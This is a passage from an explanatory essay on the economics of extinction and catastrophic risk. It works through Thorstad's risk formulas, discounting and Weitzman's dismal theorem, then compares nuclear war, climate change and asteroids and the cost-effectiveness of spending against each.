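fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's extinction risk gains half a century in expectation, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, and at 2%, it adds 1 point to the chance of reaching one worth fifty. Eliminating this century's risk gains only one century, or 10 billion lives.

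A higher risk doesn't change the value of cutting that risk by a given proportion, although many people expect it to make prevention more valuable. It reduces the value of a cut of a fixed size, such as 1 percentage point, because the gain is the size of the cut multiplied by v/r.

Later centuries might be worth more than the present one if the population or its welfare grows. Thorstad calculated the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10% if the value of a century grows in proportion to time (linear) or to time squared (quadratic).

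| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 centuries | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 centuries | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 centuries | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth greatly raises the gain from reducing extinction risk only if the risk is already low. Without growth, even cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would gain only five-ninths of a century's value.

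*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), published in the journal *Risks*, uses simulation to estimate the benefit of halving all non-natural extinction risk from 2026 to 2125. Over a range of risk drawn from experts, about 0.07% to 1.5% a year, humanity gains between 35 and 49 years of expected survival, close to the 50 years given by Thorstad's formula. The simulated gain is smaller at the top of the range because halving a yearly risk of 1.5% does not quite halve the chance of extinction over a century.

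Shortening the horizon from 1.6 million years to 10,000 hardly changed the gain, which surprised the authors. This happens because the simulation assumes a constant risk, and at a yearly risk of 0.07% or more, humanity almost never lasts 10,000 years. The simulation therefore checks the formula's consistency but gives no further evidence that the real risk is constant.

The paper's input for natural extinction risk is much too low. It is 1 in a billion a year, taken from Tegmark and Bostrom, whose bound covers only catastrophes that sterilise or destroy the planet. The paper's own figure for asteroids and comets goes up to 1 in 100 million a year, ten times its total for all natural hazards. The authors accept this mismatch as a "loose-approximation assumption". The fossil record of our closest relatives implies a risk of about 1 in 900,000 a year, more than a thousand times the paper's input.

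The error hardly matters in the expert range, where human-made risk is hundreds of times higher still. It matters when human-made risk is low, and so does the authors' choice to count only futures in which humanity dies out within the 1.6 million years. At a human-made risk of 1 in a billion a year, their formula gives a gain of about 25 years. Without that condition, the gain is about a month, because halving such a tiny risk changes almost nothing. They acknowledge that the condition could make a significant difference at low risk levels.

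The article also reports that the benefit is larger when natural risk is higher. One would expect it to be smaller, because a shorter natural future leaves less to protect. The money totals are not reliable either. The article gives two ranges for the same benefit, $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion. Multiplying its gain of 296–412 billion life-years by its figure of $13,138 per person per year gives about $3,900–5,400 trillion, which matches neither range.

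### Background risk and a possible safe future

Other threats also reduce the value of removing any one threat permanently. Thorstad calls the risk that remains the background risk. If nuclear war adds b to a background risk of n in every century, abolishing it for good lengthens humanity's expected future from 1/(n + b) to 1/n centuries. For b = 1 in 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on n:

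| Background risk per century | Centuries gained by abolishing nuclear risk for good | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,700 (natural hazards only) | 7,800 | 78 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 91 billion |
| 1 in 6 | 0.04 | 360 million |

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applied the same reasoning to a published study of biological threats. Under the study's most favourable model, saving a year of life cost $0.125 to $5. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200.

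He also criticised a calculation by Bostrom, who assumed that a billion people would be alive at any time for a billion years, giving 10^16 lives in total. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. But Bostrom's reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about 2 in a million. Flood basalts, ten-kilometre asteroids and nearby stellar explosions might together pose a risk of 5 in a million per century, if they always killed everyone. Natural hazards alone could therefore push the chance of Bostrom's future below 1 in 100 million, unless people learned to survive or prevent them.

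The simplest way to restore a very large value is to assume that risk is high now but will soon fall, an idea known as the time of perils. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the later future is worth V_safe, the gain from cutting this century's risk is roughly f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe. *High risk, low reward* gives the gain from a 10% cut when the present risk is 20%:

| Risk per century afterwards | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
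|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

A long dangerous period greatly reduces the gain from lowering risk now, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety anyway. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. Lowering the first day's risk makes sense for the first person, but the second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the first day.

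He doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Technology made the present dangerous, and future technology will be more powerful. Better cooperation would help, but some countries hold 5% or more of the world's people. If the government of such a country cared about everyone and not only its own citizens, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, but risk would need to fall by far more than a factor of 20.

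Economists offer a better argument that the future will be safer. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad accepts that this spending may be enough to prevent warming of 10 to 20 °C. He doubts that the argument extends to dangers from new technology, or that governments would spend as much as the economic model requires. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and eruptions, but these make up little of the total risk in Ord's estimates.

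*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that even a constant risk might be much lower than he supposes. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity's expected future is 1,000 years on Stern's figure and at least 10,000 on Ng's. If the two views are equally likely to be right, the average is at least 5,500 years, much longer than the average of the two rates would imply.

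This reply affects some of Thorstad's results more than others. Halving the total risk this century gains about half a century on either figure, so averaging the two doesn't change the result. But the gain from removing a nuclear risk of 1 in 1,000 is proportional to the length of the future, so it is worth about 550 million lives on the average of the two views, compared with 100 million on Stern's figure alone. For comparing particular threats, a modest chance that the total risk is low therefore matters more than the most likely value of that risk.

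### Discounting

Besides inflation and wear, economists discount future benefits mainly because they may never arrive and because of *pure time preference*, the view that later benefits matter less simply because they are later. Many philosophers reject pure time preference, since a death in 2500 seems as bad for the person who dies as one today. At a discount rate of 1% a year, 145 deaths in 500 years' time would count as much as one death now.

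A total extinction risk of 1 in 6 per century is a yearly risk of 0.18%, which reduces the value of the future as much as a discount rate of 0.18% would. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out whose risks belong in that rate. If each person has a yearly chance m of dying and humanity has a yearly chance M of dying out, a selfish person values next year's consumption at (1 − m)(1 − M) times this year's. With m at 1.25% and M at 0.18%, that is a discount rate of about 1.4%.

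If the population is constant, births offset deaths for a family that cares about its descendants, so m drops out and the family's rate is just M, 0.18%. Births can't offset M, because extinction ends every family at once. Growiec and Prettner get the same result for a planner who maximises everyone's welfare. While the population stays constant, it makes no difference whether the family counts total or average welfare.

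Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk become more impatient, which weakens the incentive to prevent extinction. This is true of investments that pay off far in the future and of prevention that lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. It is not true of prevention that removes a fixed share of the risk, because Thorstad's formula gives the same gain at any level of risk. They also allow for an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the risk, because people then expect a longer future and become more patient again.

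### How the ranking depends on who counts

People who hold what philosophers call the total view add up all lives equally, whenever they are lived. At the other extreme, some people count only those alive now.

The table compares four threats under these views, using Ord's probabilities. The row for eruptions assumes one of magnitude 8 every 17,000 years, and its figure of a billion deaths from the resulting famine is a guess. The table also assumes that warming kills 80 million people by 2100 and that the asteroid kills everyone.

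| Expected cost in lives | Nuclear war | Warming | Very large eruption | Large asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the future this century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| People alive now | 170 million | Up to 80 million | 6 million | 8,000 |
| All people, 1% discount rate | 180 million | 90 million | 7 million | 18,000 |
| All people, total risk stays at 1 in 6 | 230 million | 140 million | 12 million | 68,000 |
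| All people, 870,000-year future | 87 billion | 87 billion | 8.7 billion | 87 million |

(The discounted row treats all deaths and extinctions as if they happened today. Spreading them over the century would lower each figure by roughly a third.)

Nuclear war ranks first or joint first in every row, and asteroids rank last. The size of the gaps depends on the ethical view. For people alive now, the expected death toll from nuclear war is at least twice that from warming. The gap is wider still because some of the 80 million who die from warming have not yet been born. Counting years of life instead of lives would also widen it, because heat kills mainly old people and famine kills people of every age. Over an 870,000-year future, the two threats tie only because Ord gave both the same round number.

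The ranking is less stable when the probabilities come from different people. With Oman's upper figure for nuclear war and Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for warming, each threat has an expected long-run loss of about a billion lives. If the same table used Ord's 1 in 10,000 for eruptions, their expected loss would be 8.7 billion lives and they would rank first, as a result of mixing a cautious estimate with two confident ones. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for eruptions is about 300 times lower than Ord's and would put them behind the asteroid.

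For people alive now, the ranking of the threats depends mostly on the chance of nuclear war. Superforecasters put that chance at about 5% a century, which gives an expected death toll of 85 million, close to that of climate change.

Someone unsure about the ethics could weight each view by how plausible it seems. Giving the total view, with its 87 billion lives, a weight of just 1% adds 870 million lives to the cost of nuclear war, five times the expected deaths among people alive now. Even a small weight on the total view therefore largely determines the result. Many philosophers see this as a reason to distrust the weighting method, because the result depends mainly on whichever view involves the largest numbers.

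### The dismal theorem

All these calculations cap the loss, since no threat can destroy more than the whole future. Economists who study climate change often measure loss in consumption and welfare instead, and their standard formulas have no cap. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that this can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

The usual formula for the welfare a person gets from consumption c is

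U(c) = c^(1−α) / (1 − α)

α measures how strongly people dislike risk. For α = 3, welfare is −1/(2c²), so each tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss about 100 times as large. As consumption approaches zero, welfare falls towards minus infinity.

Suppose a fall to a tenth of today's consumption has some small probability, and each further tenfold fall causes a loss 100 times as large. If each further fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much, and the total grows without limit. The expected loss is therefore finite only if the probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow.

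Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that when people are unsure about the system itself, the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get more extreme. Observations provide a lot of information about ordinary outcomes but very little about events outside human experience, so the tail stays fat even after much learning.

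To show that this could matter in practice, he pooled 22 studies of climate sensitivity and estimated a 5% chance that it exceeds 7 °C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10 °C. He then added the extra warming from carbon that thawing soils and other natural stores would release, which raised the thresholds to 11.5 and 22.6 °C. He rounded these to 10 and 20 °C and called the results "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

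Weitzman's figures are now out of date. The IPCC's current range implies roughly a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, which Weitzman's method turns into about 7 °C with the extra feedback, not 11.5 °C. The theorem does not depend on these numbers, because it concerns the shape of the tail.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be. This limit is similar to the value governments place on preventing a death. The result depends heavily on the limit, which nobody can measure and which plays the same role as the value of the future in the calculations above.

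William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of the costs of climate change, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs special assumptions. He showed that fat tails lead to the theorem's result only if they are fat enough, or the dislike of risk is strong enough, for losses to grow faster than their probabilities shrink. He also found the infinite loss at zero consumption unrealistic. For example, if a killer asteroid could hit the Earth and a $10 trillion project could deflect it, the standard formula implies that society should pay for the project even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

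Nordhaus distinguished cases where rare events affect the best policy from cases where including ever rarer events keeps changing it without limit. For example, a building code that sets how far buildings must be from a fault might first allow for earthquakes that come once a century, then for those that come once in a thousand or ten thousand years. If the best distance eventually stops changing much, planners can stop considering rarer earthquakes. The dismal theorem describes the case where the best distance keeps growing forever.

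He looked for evidence of this in climate change and found none. Past climates put an upper limit on climate sensitivity, though a fairly high one, and the distribution of falls in consumption during past economic disasters did not have a fat enough tail. He also pointed out that the theorem does not consider policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, for example, their cost would not affect what anyone should do.

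In a 2011 symposium, the economist Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense to assume that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable to people who have almost nothing. If its value has a limit, the expected loss is finite even when the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if it gives more probability to outcomes that are bad but not extreme. Pindyck still thought the possibility of a catastrophe could justify strong climate policy, but not because of the shape of the tail.

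Baum makes the related criticism that a society that consumes nothing is dead, so its welfare should be zero, not minus infinity. In the symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular mathematical form.

Later tests have given mixed results. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem in three climate-economy models. Two did not support it, and the third did only at low discount rates. They also pooled published estimates of the damage from carbon emissions and could not reject the theorem.

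The theorem has less practical force for anyone who discounts future damage, because extreme warming would take a long time to develop. *Climate change fat tails*, a paper co-written by climate scientist Gerard Roe, stresses that the oceans warm slowly and that a very sensitive climate takes especially long to reach its final temperature. At a 1% discount rate, damage that arrives in 300 years counts for about a twentieth as much as the same damage today.

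Infinite costs would also make it impossible to rank the threats. Nuclear winter and asteroids, like climate change, could reduce consumption to almost nothing, so all three might have infinite costs. Counting lives avoids this problem as long as the number of future lives is finite.

A similar problem arises when the length of the future is uncertain. If every natural extinction rate seemed equally plausible before looking at the survival record, the expected length of the future would still be infinite after 200,000 years of survival, because of the small chance that the rate is almost zero. A limit of one billion years, when the Earth may become uninhabitable, reduces this to about 1.7 million years. That is about twice the 870,000 years in the worked comparison, so the fat tail is a minor problem here, but only because of the limit.

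### Published comparisons of the threats

Few researchers have compared nuclear war and climate change on a single scale of long-run value. One did so in an online debate about which threats count as "existential risks", using figures from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. In that calculation, nuclear war had a 3% chance of happening in a century and would reduce the value of the long-run future by 30%, for an expected loss of about 1%. Extreme climate change had a 3% chance and would reduce it by 20%, for a loss of 0.6%. An asteroid large enough to cause extinction had a 1 in a million chance, for a loss of 0.0001%.

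On these numbers, the expected long-run cost of nuclear war is about 9,000 times that of asteroids but only 1.5 times that of warming. The researcher thought the nuclear figure should be higher and the climate figure lower. Both figures are far above Ord's 0.1%, mainly because they include wars and warming that leave most people alive but make the future permanently worse.

A critic replied that the climate estimate was not based on a thorough study of the science, and found it hard to see a risk above 0.1%. He also objected that if any lasting harm counts as an existential risk, poverty does too. That is a reason to define the term narrowly, but a cost calculation should still include lasting harm.

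The size of the assumed harm is harder to defend. A typical American–Russian war would starve about a fifth of humanity, so the average war could destroy 30% of the future's value only if it did proportionally more damage to later generations than to the people alive at the time. Another critic made the same point about similar estimates, which put the yearly loss of future value from nuclear war at 0.1% and 0.3%. Those figures are about 74 and 221 times the share of humanity he expected such wars to kill each year. He thought the loss of future value should be much smaller than the share killed, because societies tend to recover.

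Grilo (2023) made a more detailed comparison in *More global warming might be good to mitigate the food shocks*. He estimated that winters caused by nuclear war, eruptions or impacts between 2024 and 2100 would reduce the value of the future by 0.372%, and that warming with a median of 2.41 °C in 2100 would reduce it by 0.00368%, about 100 times less.

The estimate for nuclear winter is based on Rodriguez's range for soot and harvest simulations by Xia's group. It is about five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, and its 5th to 95th percentile range runs from a gain of 0.7% to a loss of 2%. The famine improved the long-run future in a third of the simulated cases, which is hard to take seriously.

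For warming, Grilo combined forecasts of 0.001%, 0.001% and 0.05%. He used their geometric mean (the cube root of their product), so the highest forecast had little influence. An ordinary average would have been almost five times as high.

The 0.05% was the median from professional forecasters, after he removed the five of 26 who gave more than 1%. If he had kept them and taken the mean, those five alone would have put the forecast at 0.19% or more. With that estimate for warming, nuclear winter would have been at most twice as costly, not 100 times. Both ways of combining forecasts have defenders, and the choice affects this comparison more than anything in the climate science does.

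Grilo also considered that warming would make a sudden winter less severe. Many cool-season crops stop growing below about 5 °C, so a field that cools from 10 °C to 5 °C loses its whole harvest, while one that starts warmer might keep some. Weighing this against the harm from warming, he estimated that additional emissions would be beneficial until the median warming for 2100 reached 3.3 °C.

He did not trust this result. His range for the best level of warming ran from 0.1 to 4.3 °C, and raising the risk from warming tenfold moved his central estimate from 3.3 °C to 0.1 °C. He had crop simulations for only one starting temperature, so he guessed how much warming would offset the cold. He also assumed that warming does not make nuclear war more likely. He counted only effects on the long-run future, so he left out the 80 million deaths expected from warming by 2100.

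Johannes Ackva, a grantmaker who knows the climate literature well, made the most detailed criticisms. He thought that Grilo trusted the Robock group's research too much and compared an extreme nuclear winter with a middling climate estimate, an objection critics have also raised to other comparisons. The climate forecasts were also quick guesses, never meant for so fine a comparison. Ackva said he would not be shocked if the true risk from nuclear winter were less than a hundredth of what the group's work implies. Dividing Grilo's figure for nuclear winter by 100 gives 0.0037%, the same as his figure for warming.

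Grilo replied by comparing the two threats using the same death threshold for both. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, implied a 0.6% chance that nuclear war would kill at least 95% of humanity by 2100, and at most about a 0.02% chance that climate change would. By these figures, nuclear war was about 27 times as likely to cause such a loss, but only about five times as likely to kill 10%. Ackva said this changed his view somewhat. The site did not accept forecasts below 1% for most of the time it was collecting these, which probably made the climate figure too high and the ratio too low. But the forecasters had no better evidence than anyone else about disasters on this scale, and they may have relied on the same nuclear winter studies that Ackva distrusts.

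## What the comparisons imply for spending and policy

The value of spending another dollar on a threat depends on how much of the risk it removes as well as on the threat's expected cost. Nuclear war may have an expected long-run cost thousands of times that of asteroids, but money spent on asteroids could do more good if each dollar removed a much larger share of the risk. Current spending also matters, because the first measures against a threat are usually the cheapest and most effective.

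The American judge Richard Posner proposed a simpler rule in 2004. As Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* describes it, spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. The United States then spent about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids, which he thought inadequate. But his rule gives a ceiling and not a budget. Suppose a disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion and spending $100 million would remove 1% of the risk. The money would buy a benefit of only $10 million. The quantity to compare across threats is

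gain per dollar = probability × loss × share of the risk that a dollar removes

### Matheny's calculation for asteroids

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated what it would cost to prevent extinction by an asteroid. His inputs were:

- An impact large enough to cause extinction has a 1 in a million chance of happening within a century.
- A $20 billion programme to find and deflect asteroids would halve that chance.
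- Humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, which comes to 16 quadrillion life-years.

Halving the risk removes a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction, which saves 8 billion life-years in expectation. The cost is therefore $2.50 per life-year. Government programmes commonly value a life-year at more than $100,000, according to Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*

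*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), which Thorstad criticised, assumes that spending $250 billion would cut the extinction risk from biological threats by 1%. In its most favourable model, that risk is 500 to 20,000 times Matheny's figure for asteroids, yet the cost of $0.125 to $5 per life-year is about the same as Matheny's. The costs are similar because Matheny's programme would remove half of the asteroid risk for less than a tenth of the money.

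His result is sensitive to the inputs, however:

| Change to Matheny's inputs | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| None | $2.50 |
| Risk of 1 in 150 million, Ord's estimate after the asteroid surveys | $375 |
| Total existential risk stays at 1 in 6 per century | $6,700 |
| Only the 8 billion people now alive count, with 40 years left each | $125,000 |

If the asteroid risk is 1 in 150 million and total existential risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, the cost rises to about $1 million. The low cost therefore depends on a long future, as Thorstad's results would suggest, and on an estimate of asteroid risk that astronomers have since lowered.

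Newberry updated the calculation using the roughly $600 million that governments spent on asteroid surveys up to 2019. Before the surveys, an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide had a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting Earth within a century, and the impact would have killed an estimated 1.9 billion people. If early detection gives a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the deaths, the surveys saved 19,000 lives in expectation, at $31,600 each. For asteroids over 10 kilometres wide, Newberry assumed that an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and that 100 trillion people would otherwise live in the future, which gives $18,000 per life.

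Finishing the survey would cost perhaps another $1.2 billion. Newberry estimates that this comes to $75,000 per life saved for the smaller asteroids and $1,800 for the larger ones. But both estimates leave out the 1 in 20 chance that detection helps, and the second also leaves out the 1% chance of extinction. With the same inputs as before, the costs are about $1.5 million and $3.6 million per life, which are 48 and 200 times the cost per life of the earlier work. Both are still below the roughly $9 million that American agencies use as the value of a life, but the return can fall quickly once the cheap work is done.

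### Should effort go to the largest threat?

The asteroid test for particle colliders is one version of what Kent calls the argument of dominant risk, the claim that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face. If governments applied similar reasoning to their budgets, they would spend nothing on the asteroid threat until they had dealt with nuclear war.

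Kent finds the general argument no more convincing than the asteroid test. Nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by comparing them with the far larger number of natural deaths. He acknowledges that many thoughtful people accept some version of the argument, and says it deserves a fuller discussion than he gives it.

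The objection applies only partly to spending. Kent asked whether a physics laboratory may impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it, whereas a government that fails to remove a natural risk has not imposed it. Budgets are also limited, so money spent on a small risk is not available for a large one. But funding work on the largest threat first is correct only if a given sum would reduce each threat by the same share, and there is no reason to expect that.

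Kent also compares catastrophe risks with the standards that regulators apply elsewhere. British rules for nuclear waste did not accept an accident that might kill about five people if its yearly risk was above 1 in a million. Scaled to the world population, that standard would allow a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1 in 10^15. Before surveys, the risk from ten-kilometre asteroids was at least a million times higher. Regulators need not hold nature to the same standard as a waste site, but the comparison suggests that governments treat small risks of very large disasters more leniently than small risks of ordinary accidents.

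### What the world spends now

Climate change receives by far the most money. Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, counted $1.9 trillion of investment in cutting emissions in 2024 and $64 billion in adapting to warming. Their early estimate for all climate investment in 2025 is $2.06 trillion. Growth has slowed to about 2.5% a year, while the lowest estimate of what the world needs by 2035 is $6.2 trillion a year.

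These totals overstate what people give up to prevent warming. They include the full price of an electric car or a solar farm, even if the buyer would otherwise have paid for a petrol car or a gas plant. They also include money from private investors, many of whom expected a profit. Private investors provided more than $1.2 trillion of the 2024 total, according to a press release from the Climate Policy Initiative (2026), which published the study.

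The United States spends about $340 million a year on planetary defence. For 2026, Congress gave $300 million to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). The White House had asked for $266 million for the telescope and $38 million for the rest of planetary defence. For 2027, a House committee proposed $284 million for the telescope (American Geophysical Union, 2026), but Congress had not settled NASA's budget by mid-November (Smith, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026). NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows planetary defence funding falling to $81 million in 2028, when most of the spending on the telescope ends.

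This is already more than the 2010 National Academies estimate of $250 million a year for finding 90% of objects over 140 metres and testing a deflection. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* treats that estimate as an indefinite yearly cost, which would total $25 billion over a century, close to Matheny's $20 billion. But the search for 140-metre objects mainly protects cities and regions, so most of its value comes from lives saved this century.

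Spending on nuclear risk is hard to add up because it is spread across the budgets of foreign ministries, inspectors, armed forces and charities. As a guide to the scale, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), estimate that the nuclear measures they recommend to the US government would cost under $10 billion over ten years. Research on nuclear winter gets much less, because it has no US federal programme and private donors pay for some of the studies.

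For a rough comparison, we can assume that each doubling of spending removes the same share of any threat, so the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the risk divided by current spending. Ord's estimates of existential risk are 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. On these figures, an extra dollar spent on asteroids removes about 5.6 times as much risk as one spent on cutting emissions, although the climate risk is 1,000 times larger. If only a tenth of the climate money is a real extra cost, an extra dollar spent on cutting emissions removes 1.8 times as much risk as one spent on asteroids.

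Ord also puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. At that level, nuclear war ranks above asteroids on this test unless the world already spends more than $340 billion a year on reducing the risk. Spending is unlikely to be that high unless it includes nuclear weapons, on the view that deterrence prevents war. If the risk is 1 in a million, the low end of what Oman's odds imply, nuclear war ranks above asteroids only if current spending is below $340 million a year.

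The assumption about doublings is the weakest part of this comparison, because treaties can't be bought the way telescopes can. Several of the nuclear measures that Shulman and Thornley list cost almost nothing, such as taking American land-based missiles off high alert or promising not to launch cyberattacks on other countries' nuclear command systems. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of these measures.

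### Preparing for a famine

Arms control lowers the chance of war, and resilient foods would reduce deaths if one happened. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) estimated that planning, research and development for such foods would cost at most $400 per life saved. They assumed a 1% annual chance of a disaster that cuts world food production by 10%, and about 500 million deaths if it happened without preparation.

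Both assumptions look high compared with other estimates. Forecasters put the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people at 0.05–0.25%, and estimates from ice cores put the yearly chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at 0.04–0.16%. Together these give 0.4% at most, although Denkenberger and Pearce also counted extreme weather that ruins harvests in several regions at once. Xia's group estimated that a 7% loss would cause 255 million famine deaths, but mostly because trade would stop, and new foods are not the obvious remedy for that.

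Suppose governments spend $100 million on research and planning that stays useful for 20 years, and that the chance of a large nuclear war is 0.1% a year. Suppose also that such a war would starve 1.7 billion people only if Robock's group is right, and that there is a 50% chance it is. If the preparation saves 1% of those who would have starved, it saves 170,000 lives in expectation, at about $600 each. If it saves 0.1%, each life costs about $6,000. Newberry estimates that the most effective charities save a life for about $3,500, so preparation is better value only if it saves more than about 1 in 600 of the people who would have starved.

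Nobody has good evidence for that share. Rivers and colleagues found that new foods could feed another 17% of humanity even without trade, but their best case requires working industry and governments that act quickly. The research is also only a small part of the cost. Richards estimated that the factories to feed the United States alone would cost $530 billion, though nobody would have to build them unless the disaster happened.

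Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared the long-run value of resilient foods and AI safety research, and concluded that the foods were probably the better use of the next dollar. That conclusion depends on how much lasting damage a famine would do to the survivors' descendants. Published guesses for a nuclear war range from a loss of 30% of the future's value to a tiny fraction of 1%, so the long-run case for resilient foods is much weaker than the case based on deaths. Denkenberger helped to found ALLFED, which promotes these foods.

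### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They apply the method American agencies use to assess road safety and pollution rules. Officials estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, then use that to calculate the value of a statistical life.

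A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. Because the world population is below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill more than half of all people. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

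They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, mostly for protection against pandemics, and judge that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
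- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the life-years saved belong to people alive in 2025, so their share is worth $517 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even when the calculation leaves out foreigners and the unborn. With the paper's best estimate of a 0.5-point cut, an $11.8 million value per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

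The 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is a judgement rather than a measurement. They ask the reader to imagine thousands of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their most cautious figures, the package's benefit to people alive today is less than its cost if it cuts the risk by less than 0.077 points, about a twenty-fourth of the decade's risk. A package can also pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail it on their own.

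Spending on nuclear measures can be assessed separately. A 5% risk per century is about 0.5% per decade. If $10 billion of spending removed a hundredth of that risk, the benefit to Americans would be about $33 billion, using the cautious figures. If a typical war starved 1.7 billion people instead of 5 billion, the benefit would fall to about $11 billion, barely more than the cost. Both estimates assume that Americans face the same danger as everyone else, but the United States would probably be a target and could lose most of its harvest.

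Some measures are worth the expense only if countries share it. Shulman and Thornley say that a country acting alone would not gain enough from replacing its fossil fuels to justify the cost, but that a group of countries would benefit if they all did so.

### What longtermism would add

Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often argue for preventing extinction because it would keep so many people from ever existing. Shulman and Thornley think governments cannot base policy on that argument, because it would lead to measures that voters would reject. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might also pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies.

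"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role" argues that longtermists should ask for policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would probably reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would. The best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point on its own, but only a quarter of a point if the other chance has already been halved.

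Longtermism mainly adds a reason to pay for things that help later generations but hardly anyone alive now. The chief example is a refuge where a few thousand people could survive a disaster and rebuild. It would save too few lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it would lower the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each for a refuge, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it. The grain to feed 5,000 people for ten years would cost only a few million dollars, so most of the money could go on shelter, equipment and training.

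Some survey evidence suggests that people are sympathetic to reducing extinction risk, but it doesn't show how much tax, if any, they would accept to pay for it. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when people were prompted to consider long-term consequences. In a more recent survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 92.4% of participants thought humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk, and they rated governments as the most able to do so.

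Even if a modest policy reduces extinction risk almost as much as a stricter one, the difference may still be large to a longtermist. If the stricter policy removed 0.01 percentage points more risk, and the future would hold 87 trillion people, it would save 8.7 billion more lives in expectation. For anyone who accepts that figure, the case for the modest policy has to rest on democratic grounds and on what is achievable.

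### Where nuclear war and climate change rank

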